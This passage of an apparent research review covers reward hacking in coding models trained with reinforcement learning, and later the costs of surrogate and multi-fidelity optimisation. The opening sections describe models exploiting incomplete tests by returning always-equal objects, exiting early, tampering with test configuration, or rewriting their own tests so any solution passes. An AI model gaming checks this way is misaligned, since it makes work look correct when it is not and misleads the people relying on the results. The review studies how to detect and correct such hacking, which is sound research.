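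Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, switched the reward itself. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming-contest problems. The proxy was an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, which a program could exploit by returning an object that compares equal to anything, exiting early, or tampering with the test configuration. The faithful objective was the complete set of tests.

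During training on the proxy, the share of solutions that passed the faithful tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Sustained hacking began around step 164. Beigi and colleagues define this as at least 25% of answers exploiting the proxy in two consecutive evaluations. At about step 180, when 40% of answers exploited the proxy, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards.

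With the faithful reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while fully correct solutions recovered to about 49%. This is direct evidence that a faithful phase can quickly suppress a learned exploit. However, when one copy went back to the original proxy after 80 faithful steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

They also tested whether the model could still identify and explain the exploits. They showed it a fixed set of exploiting programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the proxy would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the programs before the switch and about 73% during the faithful phase.

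That knowledge is not harmful in itself, since a good code reviewer would give the same answers. It also isn't needed to explain the quick return of exploits. If 3% of answers still exploit the proxy, a group of eight contains at least one exploit 22% of the time, so the proxy can start reinforcing exploits at once. A better control would have been to train a policy on the faithful reward from the beginning and then switch it to the proxy. Comparing how quickly the two policies came to exploit the proxy would show how much the earlier hacking contributed.

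The switch was also easier here than in the example with 99% exploits. At a hacking rate of 40%, fewer than 0.1% of eight-answer groups consist entirely of exploits, so nearly every group has other answers to compare with the exploits. The experiment does not show whether the faithful reward would have worked as quickly if nearly every answer had been an exploit before the switch.

These timings suggest that an alternating schedule would need short proxy phases. Hacking took about 20 faithful steps to fall to 6% and about 22 proxy steps to return to 25%. If both figures held in every cycle, roughly half the steps would have to be faithful to keep hacking below 25%. This is a rough estimate from one model, and the 22 proxy steps came after 80 faithful steps, not 20.

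Repairing only part of the proxy shifted the hacking to the exploit that remained. Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits in some copies, and 60 steps later the third appeared in 49% to 61% of answers, depending on which one it was. When they gave random rewards instead, the model's ability to explain exploits fell back to about its original level within 70 steps. But random rewards are hardly a remedy, because they don't teach the model to solve the task.

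A drop in hacking can be temporary even when the reward never changes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding policies that could rewrite their own tests. In the first ten steps or so, they often tried this but wrote tests that their own solutions failed. They then turned to solving the problems honestly. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time so that any solution passed, and hacking became their main strategy. Someone who checked only the hacking rate around step 20 might have thought the hacking had stopped for good.

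The results from Beigi and colleagues suggest that an exploit could return quickly if a method relaxes its correction once the exploit disappears. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes such a method. A language model looks for new exploits during training and writes penalties for them, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. If an exploit returned, the system could add its penalty again, but the policy would have benefited from the exploit in the meantime.

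### Effects beyond the exploited task

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a language model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment clearly increased when models began to exploit their rewards, but not in runs that never learned to do so. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 after reward hacking in Anthropic's production training environments. An evaluation of a faithful phase therefore has to check both whether the policy stops using the exploit and whether its other behaviour recovers.

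Either result can occur without the other. Inoculation prompting uses training instructions that present the exploit as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to exploit their rewards under such instructions behaved much better elsewhere and were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to exploit them.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can do well on standard tests and still have problems those tests miss. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then trained it further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was told to answer in a format similar to the original coding tasks, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found misalignment that appeared only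 in some contexts after further training.

A rate of 0.41% is still low, so the later training removed most of the effect. Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset worked much less well. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to ordinary questions but 22.3% of the time with the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues did not design the two experiments as a comparison, but the difference suggests that correction works better after the bad training than mixed in with it.

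The content of the correction matters too. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. Afterward, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Epifano then trained it for 107 more steps on one of three sets of examples.

| Examples in the extra training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
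|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.9% |

Training on correct answers about the same subject worked far better than training on general good behaviour, even when the questions were new. Medical answers improved but remained somewhat worse than the original model's. Epifano leaves open whether the extra training removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

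In another experiment, Epifano trained a model on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with benign ones. Its hacking score was 63.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples before training made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points. The model did not become broadly misaligned. In every version, at most 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, so a test of general behaviour would have missed the hacking.

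These experiments by Epifano and by Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and neither model had learned its bad behaviour from a reward. But supervised examples could help a faithful phase because they supply honest answers, so the policy doesn't have to produce one first. If a short round of examples raised the share of honest answers from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one honest one would rise from 8% to 83%. Reinforcement learning with the faithful reward would then have honest answers to strengthen in most groups.

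### Many cheap labels and a few good ones

People have to write or check such examples, and the budget may not cover many. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap labels that are often wrong and expensive ones that are correct. The tasks were questions with two possible labels, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, at an assumed $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, as in a staged schedule.

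| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels were the better purchase on a very small budget, because it could buy too few correct labels to teach the model much. There was no reason to buy cheap labels on a large budget, and a mix worked best in between. At $257, a 90% share of cheap labels means roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so about half of the money went to each kind.

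Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only for the examples on which the model was least certain after the cheap phase. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain within the variation between runs, and at higher budgets it made no difference. The method is also poorly suited to finding exploits. If the cheap labels have trained the model to make a mistake confidently, the examples where it does so won't get correct labels. Jin and Sendhoff's strategy is more likely to find such mistakes, because it gives faithful scores to the candidates that the proxy ranks highest.

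The best division also depends on the model. On a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to bring out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore need cheap labels less, though Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak.

They measured labelling errors, not exploitation, because the cheap labels covered a fixed set of examples and the model could not change which ones it saw. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, so a reward model that was accurate at the start becomes less accurate on the policy's new answers. Faithful labels bought at the start cannot cover answers that the policy has not yet learned to give. Part of the budget therefore has to go to labelling the policy's latest answers, as in the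 rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran.

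## What a schedule costs and when it pays

Mallen and Belrose fixed a budget and looked for the best way to spend it. A designer choosing a schedule more often has a target quality and wants to reach it at a lower cost than by searching on the faithful objective alone. Whether a schedule does this depends on its faithful fraction, the cost ratio of its proxy, and how many extra evaluations the search needs because most of its scores come from that proxy.

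### The break-even point

Take one faithful evaluation as the unit of cost. With a faithful fraction q and a cost ratio r, the average evaluation in a schedule costs

q + (1 − q) × r.

Suppose a faithful-only search needs N evaluations to reach the target quality and the schedule needs g times as many. The schedule costs g × N × (q + (1 − q) × r) and the faithful-only search costs N, so the schedule pays when

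g < 1 / (q + (1 − q) × r).

If the proxy is a hundred times cheaper than the faithful objective (r = 0.01) and half of the evaluations are faithful, the right-hand side is 1.98. A schedule that needs no extra evaluations then cuts the cost roughly in half, while one that needs twice as many saves nothing. If a tenth of the evaluations are faithful, the right-hand side rises to about nine.

| Cost ratio r | Limit on g, half faithful | Limit on g, a tenth faithful | Limit on g, a hundredth faithful |
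|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 0 (free proxy) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Speeding up the proxy soon makes little difference. If a tenth of the evaluations are faithful, a proxy a hundred times faster than the faithful objective limits the overall speedup to 9.2 times, and one that takes no time at all raises that limit only to 10. If a surrogate's false optima force half of the evaluations to be faithful, as Jin and Sendhoff's results suggest, even an instantaneous proxy can at most halve the total time. A proxy can exceed these limits if it also shortens the search, so that g is less than 1.

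Screening usually has a large g and a small q. A round that scores 100 offspring on this proxy and tests five of them on the faithful objective uses 6 units for 105 evaluations, so screening can run up to 17.5 times as many evaluations as a faithful-only search and still break even.

### Costs outside the formula

A surrogate needs faithful scores before the search starts, and a final population with only proxy scores needs faithful ones at the end. If these extra evaluations number s, and all other overheads cost as much as h faithful evaluations, the schedule pays when

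g × (q + (1 − q) × r) + (s + h) / N < 1.

The extra evaluations can take up much of a small budget. In *Addressing Heterogeneous Evaluation Times in Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization*, Santoshkumar and Deb (2025) gave each search a budget of 300 full evaluations. They used 100 on initial designs to train the surrogates and reserved 50 to check the final population, leaving half for the search. The initial designs also supplied the starting population, so they were not all overhead.

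Refitting takes computing time, which for some surrogates grows quickly with the number of data points. The usual method of fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of that number, so fitting ten times as many scores takes about a thousand times as long. Refitting can therefore delay a schedule that feeds all its proxy scores into such a model.

The formula leaves out the time spent waiting for faithful tests, which also matters. Suppose a faithful test takes ten minutes and a generation has 100 candidates. With 100 machines, testing all the candidates takes ten minutes, and so does testing only five, so screening saves machine time but doesn't shorten the wait. Alternating whole generations does shorten it, because the proxy generations finish almost at once. With a single robot, five tests take 50 minutes, and the computers that run the proxy may sit idle meanwhile.

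The least predictable cost is removing the exploits that spread under the proxy. In the two-type model of exploits and honest solutions, removing them after 25 proxy generations took 14 faithful generations. At a cost ratio of 0.01, those 39 generations cost as much as 14.25 faithful ones, nearly all of it for the removal. A faithful-only search that reached the same quality in 14 generations would have cost less.

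Sometimes the repair never succeeds. In *Efficient Use of Partially Converged Simulations in Evolutionary Optimization*, Branke, Asafuddoula and colleagues (2016) built a test function with two valleys and six levels of accuracy, where lower values are better. The right-hand valley is deeper by 2 at the least accurate level, which takes the least computation, but the left-hand valley is deeper by 2 at the most accurate level. One of their schedules started at the least accurate level and moved up through the others, giving each an equal share of the budget.

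Over 100 runs, that schedule ended with an average of −14.19, compared with −16.29 for a search that used the most accurate level throughout. Its best run reached −14.475, exactly 2 above the lowest value that any method found. The two valleys have the same shape at the most accurate level and differ only in depth, so none of the 100 runs finished in the better one. The population had already settled in the worse valley before the search began using the accurate scores.

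### An electric motor with half the simulations

Han, Yang and Kang (2026) measured most of these costs together in *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach*. They evolved the dimensions of an electric motor to reduce its iron loss, the power its steel core wastes as heat. The faithful objective was a physics simulation that took about two minutes per design. The proxy was a group of five neural networks that predicted each design's loss, with an uncertainty in watts.

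In each round of their schedule, several generations evolve on the surrogate alone. The program then takes the round's starting population and its best results, simulates every design whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and refits the surrogate to the new data. The threshold stayed at 18 W in one version. In another, a language model adjusted it between rounds by comparing the surrogate's recent errors with its uncertainty estimates.

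Every method in the table scored 300 candidates, averaged over four runs. The simulation counts for the last three methods include 100 designs used to train the surrogate.

| Method | Simulations | Hours | Iron loss of the final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 300 | 11.1 | 86.4 W |
| Surrogate only | 100 | 3.8 | 129.5 W |
| Schedule with a fixed threshold | 136 | 5.1 | 92.5 W |
| Schedule with an adjusted threshold | 144 | 5.3 | 87.2 W |

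The fixed threshold sent 36 of the 300 candidates to the simulator, a faithful fraction of 12%. If the proxy used almost no compute, the basic formula would give about an eightfold saving over simulating every candidate. Including the 100 training designs raises the compute to 0.12 + 100/300, or 45% of that for a simulation-only search, close to the measured 46%. Training the surrogate therefore reduced the saving from about eightfold to about twofold. If a longer search scored 3,000 candidates with the same faithful fraction and training set, it would need about 15% of the simulation-only compute.

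This comparison fixes the number of evaluations and lets quality vary, so it doesn't show whether the schedule can reach the same quality with fewer evaluations. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. With 150 simulations and unlimited surrogate scores, the schedule reached 89.8 W with the fixed threshold and 83.9 W with the adjusted one. The simulation-only search achieved about the same with 300 simulations, so the schedule used roughly half as many for equal quality.

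The simulations prevented failures that appeared in the surrogate-only search. That search's predicted loss kept falling, but when Han and colleagues simulated its best designs from each round, the true loss rose slightly in the third and fourth rounds. In a version with two objectives, low loss and high torque, 28 of the 57 designs that this search selected had impossible geometry, so the simulator could not run them. These 28 designs fit the definition of exploits, and the surrogate's predictions for them were probably wrong because it was trained only on feasible designs. In the same version, the schedules used about 53% fewer simulations than the simulation-only search and scored 8–10% lower on a standard measure of the quality of the whole set of designs.

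The uncertainty estimates were least reliable when the search moved somewhere new. In one run, it found a region with much lower losses. There, the surrogate's errors averaged about 110 W, although its estimated uncertainty was about 27 W. The language model lowered the threshold, and the number of simulations rose from three in that round to 15 in the next. Another rule forbade raising the threshold after a round without simulations, because such a round gives no evidence for trusting the surrogate more. It is still uncertain whether adjusting the threshold helps. With two objectives and a fixed simulation budget, the constant threshold did better at every budget.

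### Paying only for the accuracy that selection needs

Many simulators have a setting that trades accuracy for speed, so a search can use a range of proxies instead of one. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to Solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez, 2024) presents OPTECOT, a method that chooses this setting during the run. OPTECOT scores a sample of candidates, usually ten, at full accuracy and at several faster settings. It then uses the fastest setting it finds whose ranking correlates above 0.95 with the full-accuracy ranking. It repeats the check when the spread of scores in the population changes markedly.

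On a wind-farm layout problem, OPTECOT needed on average 46% of the original time to reach the same quality. For a simulated swimming robot it needed 53%. On a turbine design problem it helped only during the first 70% of the run. By then, the search at full accuracy had nearly converged, and it gave better designs from that point on. Echevarrieta and colleagues therefore recommend using the original objective throughout when the budget is large enough.

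This is partly because candidates become more alike as a search converges, so ranking them correctly takes more accuracy. The checks also take time. In the worst case, a single check takes longer than 31 full evaluations, which is over one and a half generations for a population of 20. OPTECOT limits the total time spent on checks to a quarter of the running time.

For each problem, a fixed setting also reached the original quality in 24–59% of the original time, and on two of the four problems the best fixed setting beat OPTECOT. But a designer would have to run the search at several settings to find it, which would take more time than the setting saved.

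The study measured speed and quality and did not look for exploits. The swimming robot's proxy used time steps up to ten times longer, which is much like the shortcut that Cheney's vibrating robots exploited. If a sample of ten contained one exploit that the proxy ranked first and the full simulation ranked last, the correlation would drop to about 0.45, and OPTECOT would move to a more accurate setting. But with a population of 20, a sample of ten misses a lone exploit half the time.

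Branke and colleagues choose the accuracy separately for each candidate. Their main example is a toy submarine, with drag as the objective. The water-flow simulation refines its drag estimate over 100 iterations, and the program can stop it early and resume it later. For each stopping point, the program estimates how often a ranking at that point is later reversed. The simulation stops at the first point where more iterations would have less than about a 5% chance of changing whether the candidate survives.

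In 30 runs, this method needed about 40,000 units of computing to match what full simulations achieved with 100,000. The benchmark replaced the real simulator with statistical models fitted to 284 simulated designs, so that other researchers could repeat it with little computing.

The method also guards against candidates that look excellent after a few iterations and would otherwise survive indefinitely without a full simulation. In each generation, among the likely survivors that haven't been fully simulated, the program fully simulates the one whose ranking it rates most reliable. This is a sensible way to find exploits, because a convincing exploit ranks among the best with high confidence on the proxy score. The step visibly improved the results on the submarine, and it adds at most one full simulation per generation.

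Santoshkumar and Deb save effort within a single evaluation. An engineering design often has several objectives and constraints, such as weight, cost and a stress limit, and each may need its own simulation. Their method predicts every objective and constraint with surrogates and runs only the simulations likely to matter. For example, it skips the stress simulation if the predicted stress is far below the limit, but runs it if the prediction is within one standard deviation of the limit. If the surrogates predict that a design clearly breaks any constraint, the method runs no simulations for that design.

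They compared selective simulation with a search that also used surrogates but simulated every objective and constraint of each design it tested. With equal budgets and 15 runs per case, selective simulation was significantly better in 33 of 43 cases, and there was no significant difference in the other ten. Those ten include all five cases for one test problem, on which selective simulation's median error was 1.5 to 2.7 times higher.

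The method's advantage was larger when the simulation it could skip was slow. On one problem, its error was about half that of the other search when the constraint took 17% of the evaluation time, and about a seventeenth when the constraint took 80%. These figures compare quality at equal computing time, so they don't show how much time the method would save.

Skipping simulations can also let exploits survive the search. If a surrogate predicts the wrong stress for a design with high confidence, the program never simulates that stress during the search. Only the final check reveals the error, when it is too late to breed a replacement.

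### When a cheap source is worse than none

All these methods assume that the proxy carries useful information. The harm from a poor proxy is easy to see in Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems that allow very few tests. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts each untested candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction, and uses both to choose the next test. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation also chooses whether each test uses the proxy or the faithful objective, and fits one model to the results of both.

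*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) compared a multi-fidelity search with one that used only the expensive source. The cheap source cost a fifth as much. When it was a biased version of the true objective, the multi-fidelity search converged faster. When it was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity search never did as well as the search without it. The results were averaged over 100 repetitions, so this was not bad luck. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the search spent too much of its budget learning that the two sources were unrelated.

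At every step, their remedy also identifies the expensive test that a search without the cheap source would run. The program runs that test unless the combined model can already predict its result precisely and the multi-fidelity choice is also expected to provide enough information for its cost. They prove that, with high probability, the result is not much worse than without the cheap source. The proof assumes that both sources fit the statistical model, including that their scores change smoothly. A narrow exploit with a sudden jump in its proxy score could violate that assumption.

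An evolutionary search can even finish with worse solutions than its random starting population. This happened when Branke and colleagues made the low-fidelity levels of a test problem unrelated to the true objective and ran searches that used only those levels. Their adaptive method detected the mismatch and did nearly as well as a search at full accuracy.

Judge, Mroz and colleagues (2024) found in *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* that adding a cheap source helped in only two of four problems. It helped consistently only when its correlation with the expensive source was above 0.9 and it was 10 to 100 times cheaper. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they averaged only five runs per setting, and on one problem a single run had given the opposite result.

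In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend a cost ratio below 0.1, ideally around 0.05, and an R² above 0.8. R² is the share of the variation in the expensive scores that the cheap scores account for. Three real chemistry problems with cheap sources at least roughly this good gave discounts of 0.56 to 0.68, where a positive discount means that the cheap source saved money. For one of these problems, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues raised the cost ratio from 0.167 to 0.5 and lowered R² from 0.99 to 0.49. The discount fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with one rule for choosing tests and to −1 with another, so the search using the second rule would have done much better without the cheap source.

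In their successful cases, fewer than 40% of the tests used the expensive source. That is less than the half that Jin and Sendhoff needed, but the problems in these cases had accurate cheap sources and no deliberately added false optimum.

Thresholds on overall correlation protect poorly against exploits. Suppose 990 honest candidates have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them perfectly. Suppose also that ten exploits have a true score of 0 and a proxy score of 1. Over all 1,000 candidates, the correlation is about 0.94 and R² is about 0.88, so the proxy passes both thresholds, yet its ten highest-ranked candidates are all exploits. If a designer estimated the correlation from 20 random candidates, the sample would include no exploits 82% of the time.

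In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that agreement on the best candidates matters more than R². They made 126 versions of a chemistry problem, varying R² separately from the overlap between the two sources' ten best candidates. They then compared the standard Gaussian process with neural networks trained on the cheap scores and corrected with the expensive ones. The networks' advantage grew steeply as the overlap shrank but hardly changed with R². Every method in this comparison used the cheap source, so the results don't show how much overlap makes such a source worth using.

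*Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2022) proposes a method that identifies which cheap sources are trustworthy, uses them only to explore, and relies on the expensive source to refine the best candidates. As with screening, a flawed proxy can still lead to wasted tests, but it is less likely to determine the final choice.

### What extra faithful evaluation bought

Only a few studies vary the amount of faithful evaluation while keeping the rest of the search the same. Han and colleagues did so by changing the uncertainty threshold in a larger version of their motor search. At 30 W, the program simulated very few designs. The uncertainty was low only because the search stayed close to its training data, and it never reached the best designs. Lowering the threshold to 18 W more than halved the iron loss. Lowering it again to 12 W took almost another hour and reduced the loss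 by a further 1.5 W, too little to be sure of with four runs.

In the fixed-budget experiment, how the extra simulations were used mattered as much as how many there were. With 100 simulations, split evenly between training and checking, the schedule did worse than simulation alone, because 50 designs were too few to train the surrogate or its uncertainty estimates. Adding 50 simulations for training improved the schedule's results greatly, and so did then adding another 50 for checking. The simulation-only search gained very little from the same 100 extra simulations.

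For the submarine, Branke and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, so they could evaluate fewer candidates when the simulations were more accurate. Of the fixed stopping points, stopping every simulation halfway gave the best results, both on average and in the worst run.

| Study | Change | Result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, threshold | 30 W to 24 W, 0.45 hours more | Iron loss from 134.5 to 85.2 W |
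| Same | 24 W to 18 W, 1.16 hours more | From 85.2 to 58.5 W |
| Same | 18 W to 12 W, 0.97 hours more | From 58.5 to 57.0 W |
| Han and colleagues, fixed budget, 18 W threshold | 100 to 150 simulations | From 126.0 to 89.8 W |
| Same | 150 to 200 simulations | From 89.8 to 59.1 W |
| Han and colleagues, simulation only | 100 to 200 simulations | From 109.8 to about 105 W |
| Branke and colleagues, submarine | 5 to 50 iterations per candidate, same total budget | Average drag from 0.086 to 0.065, worst run from 0.102 to 0.081 |
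| Same | 50 to 100 iterations per candidate, same total budget | Average drag from 0.065 to 0.074, worst run from 0.081 to 0.093 |
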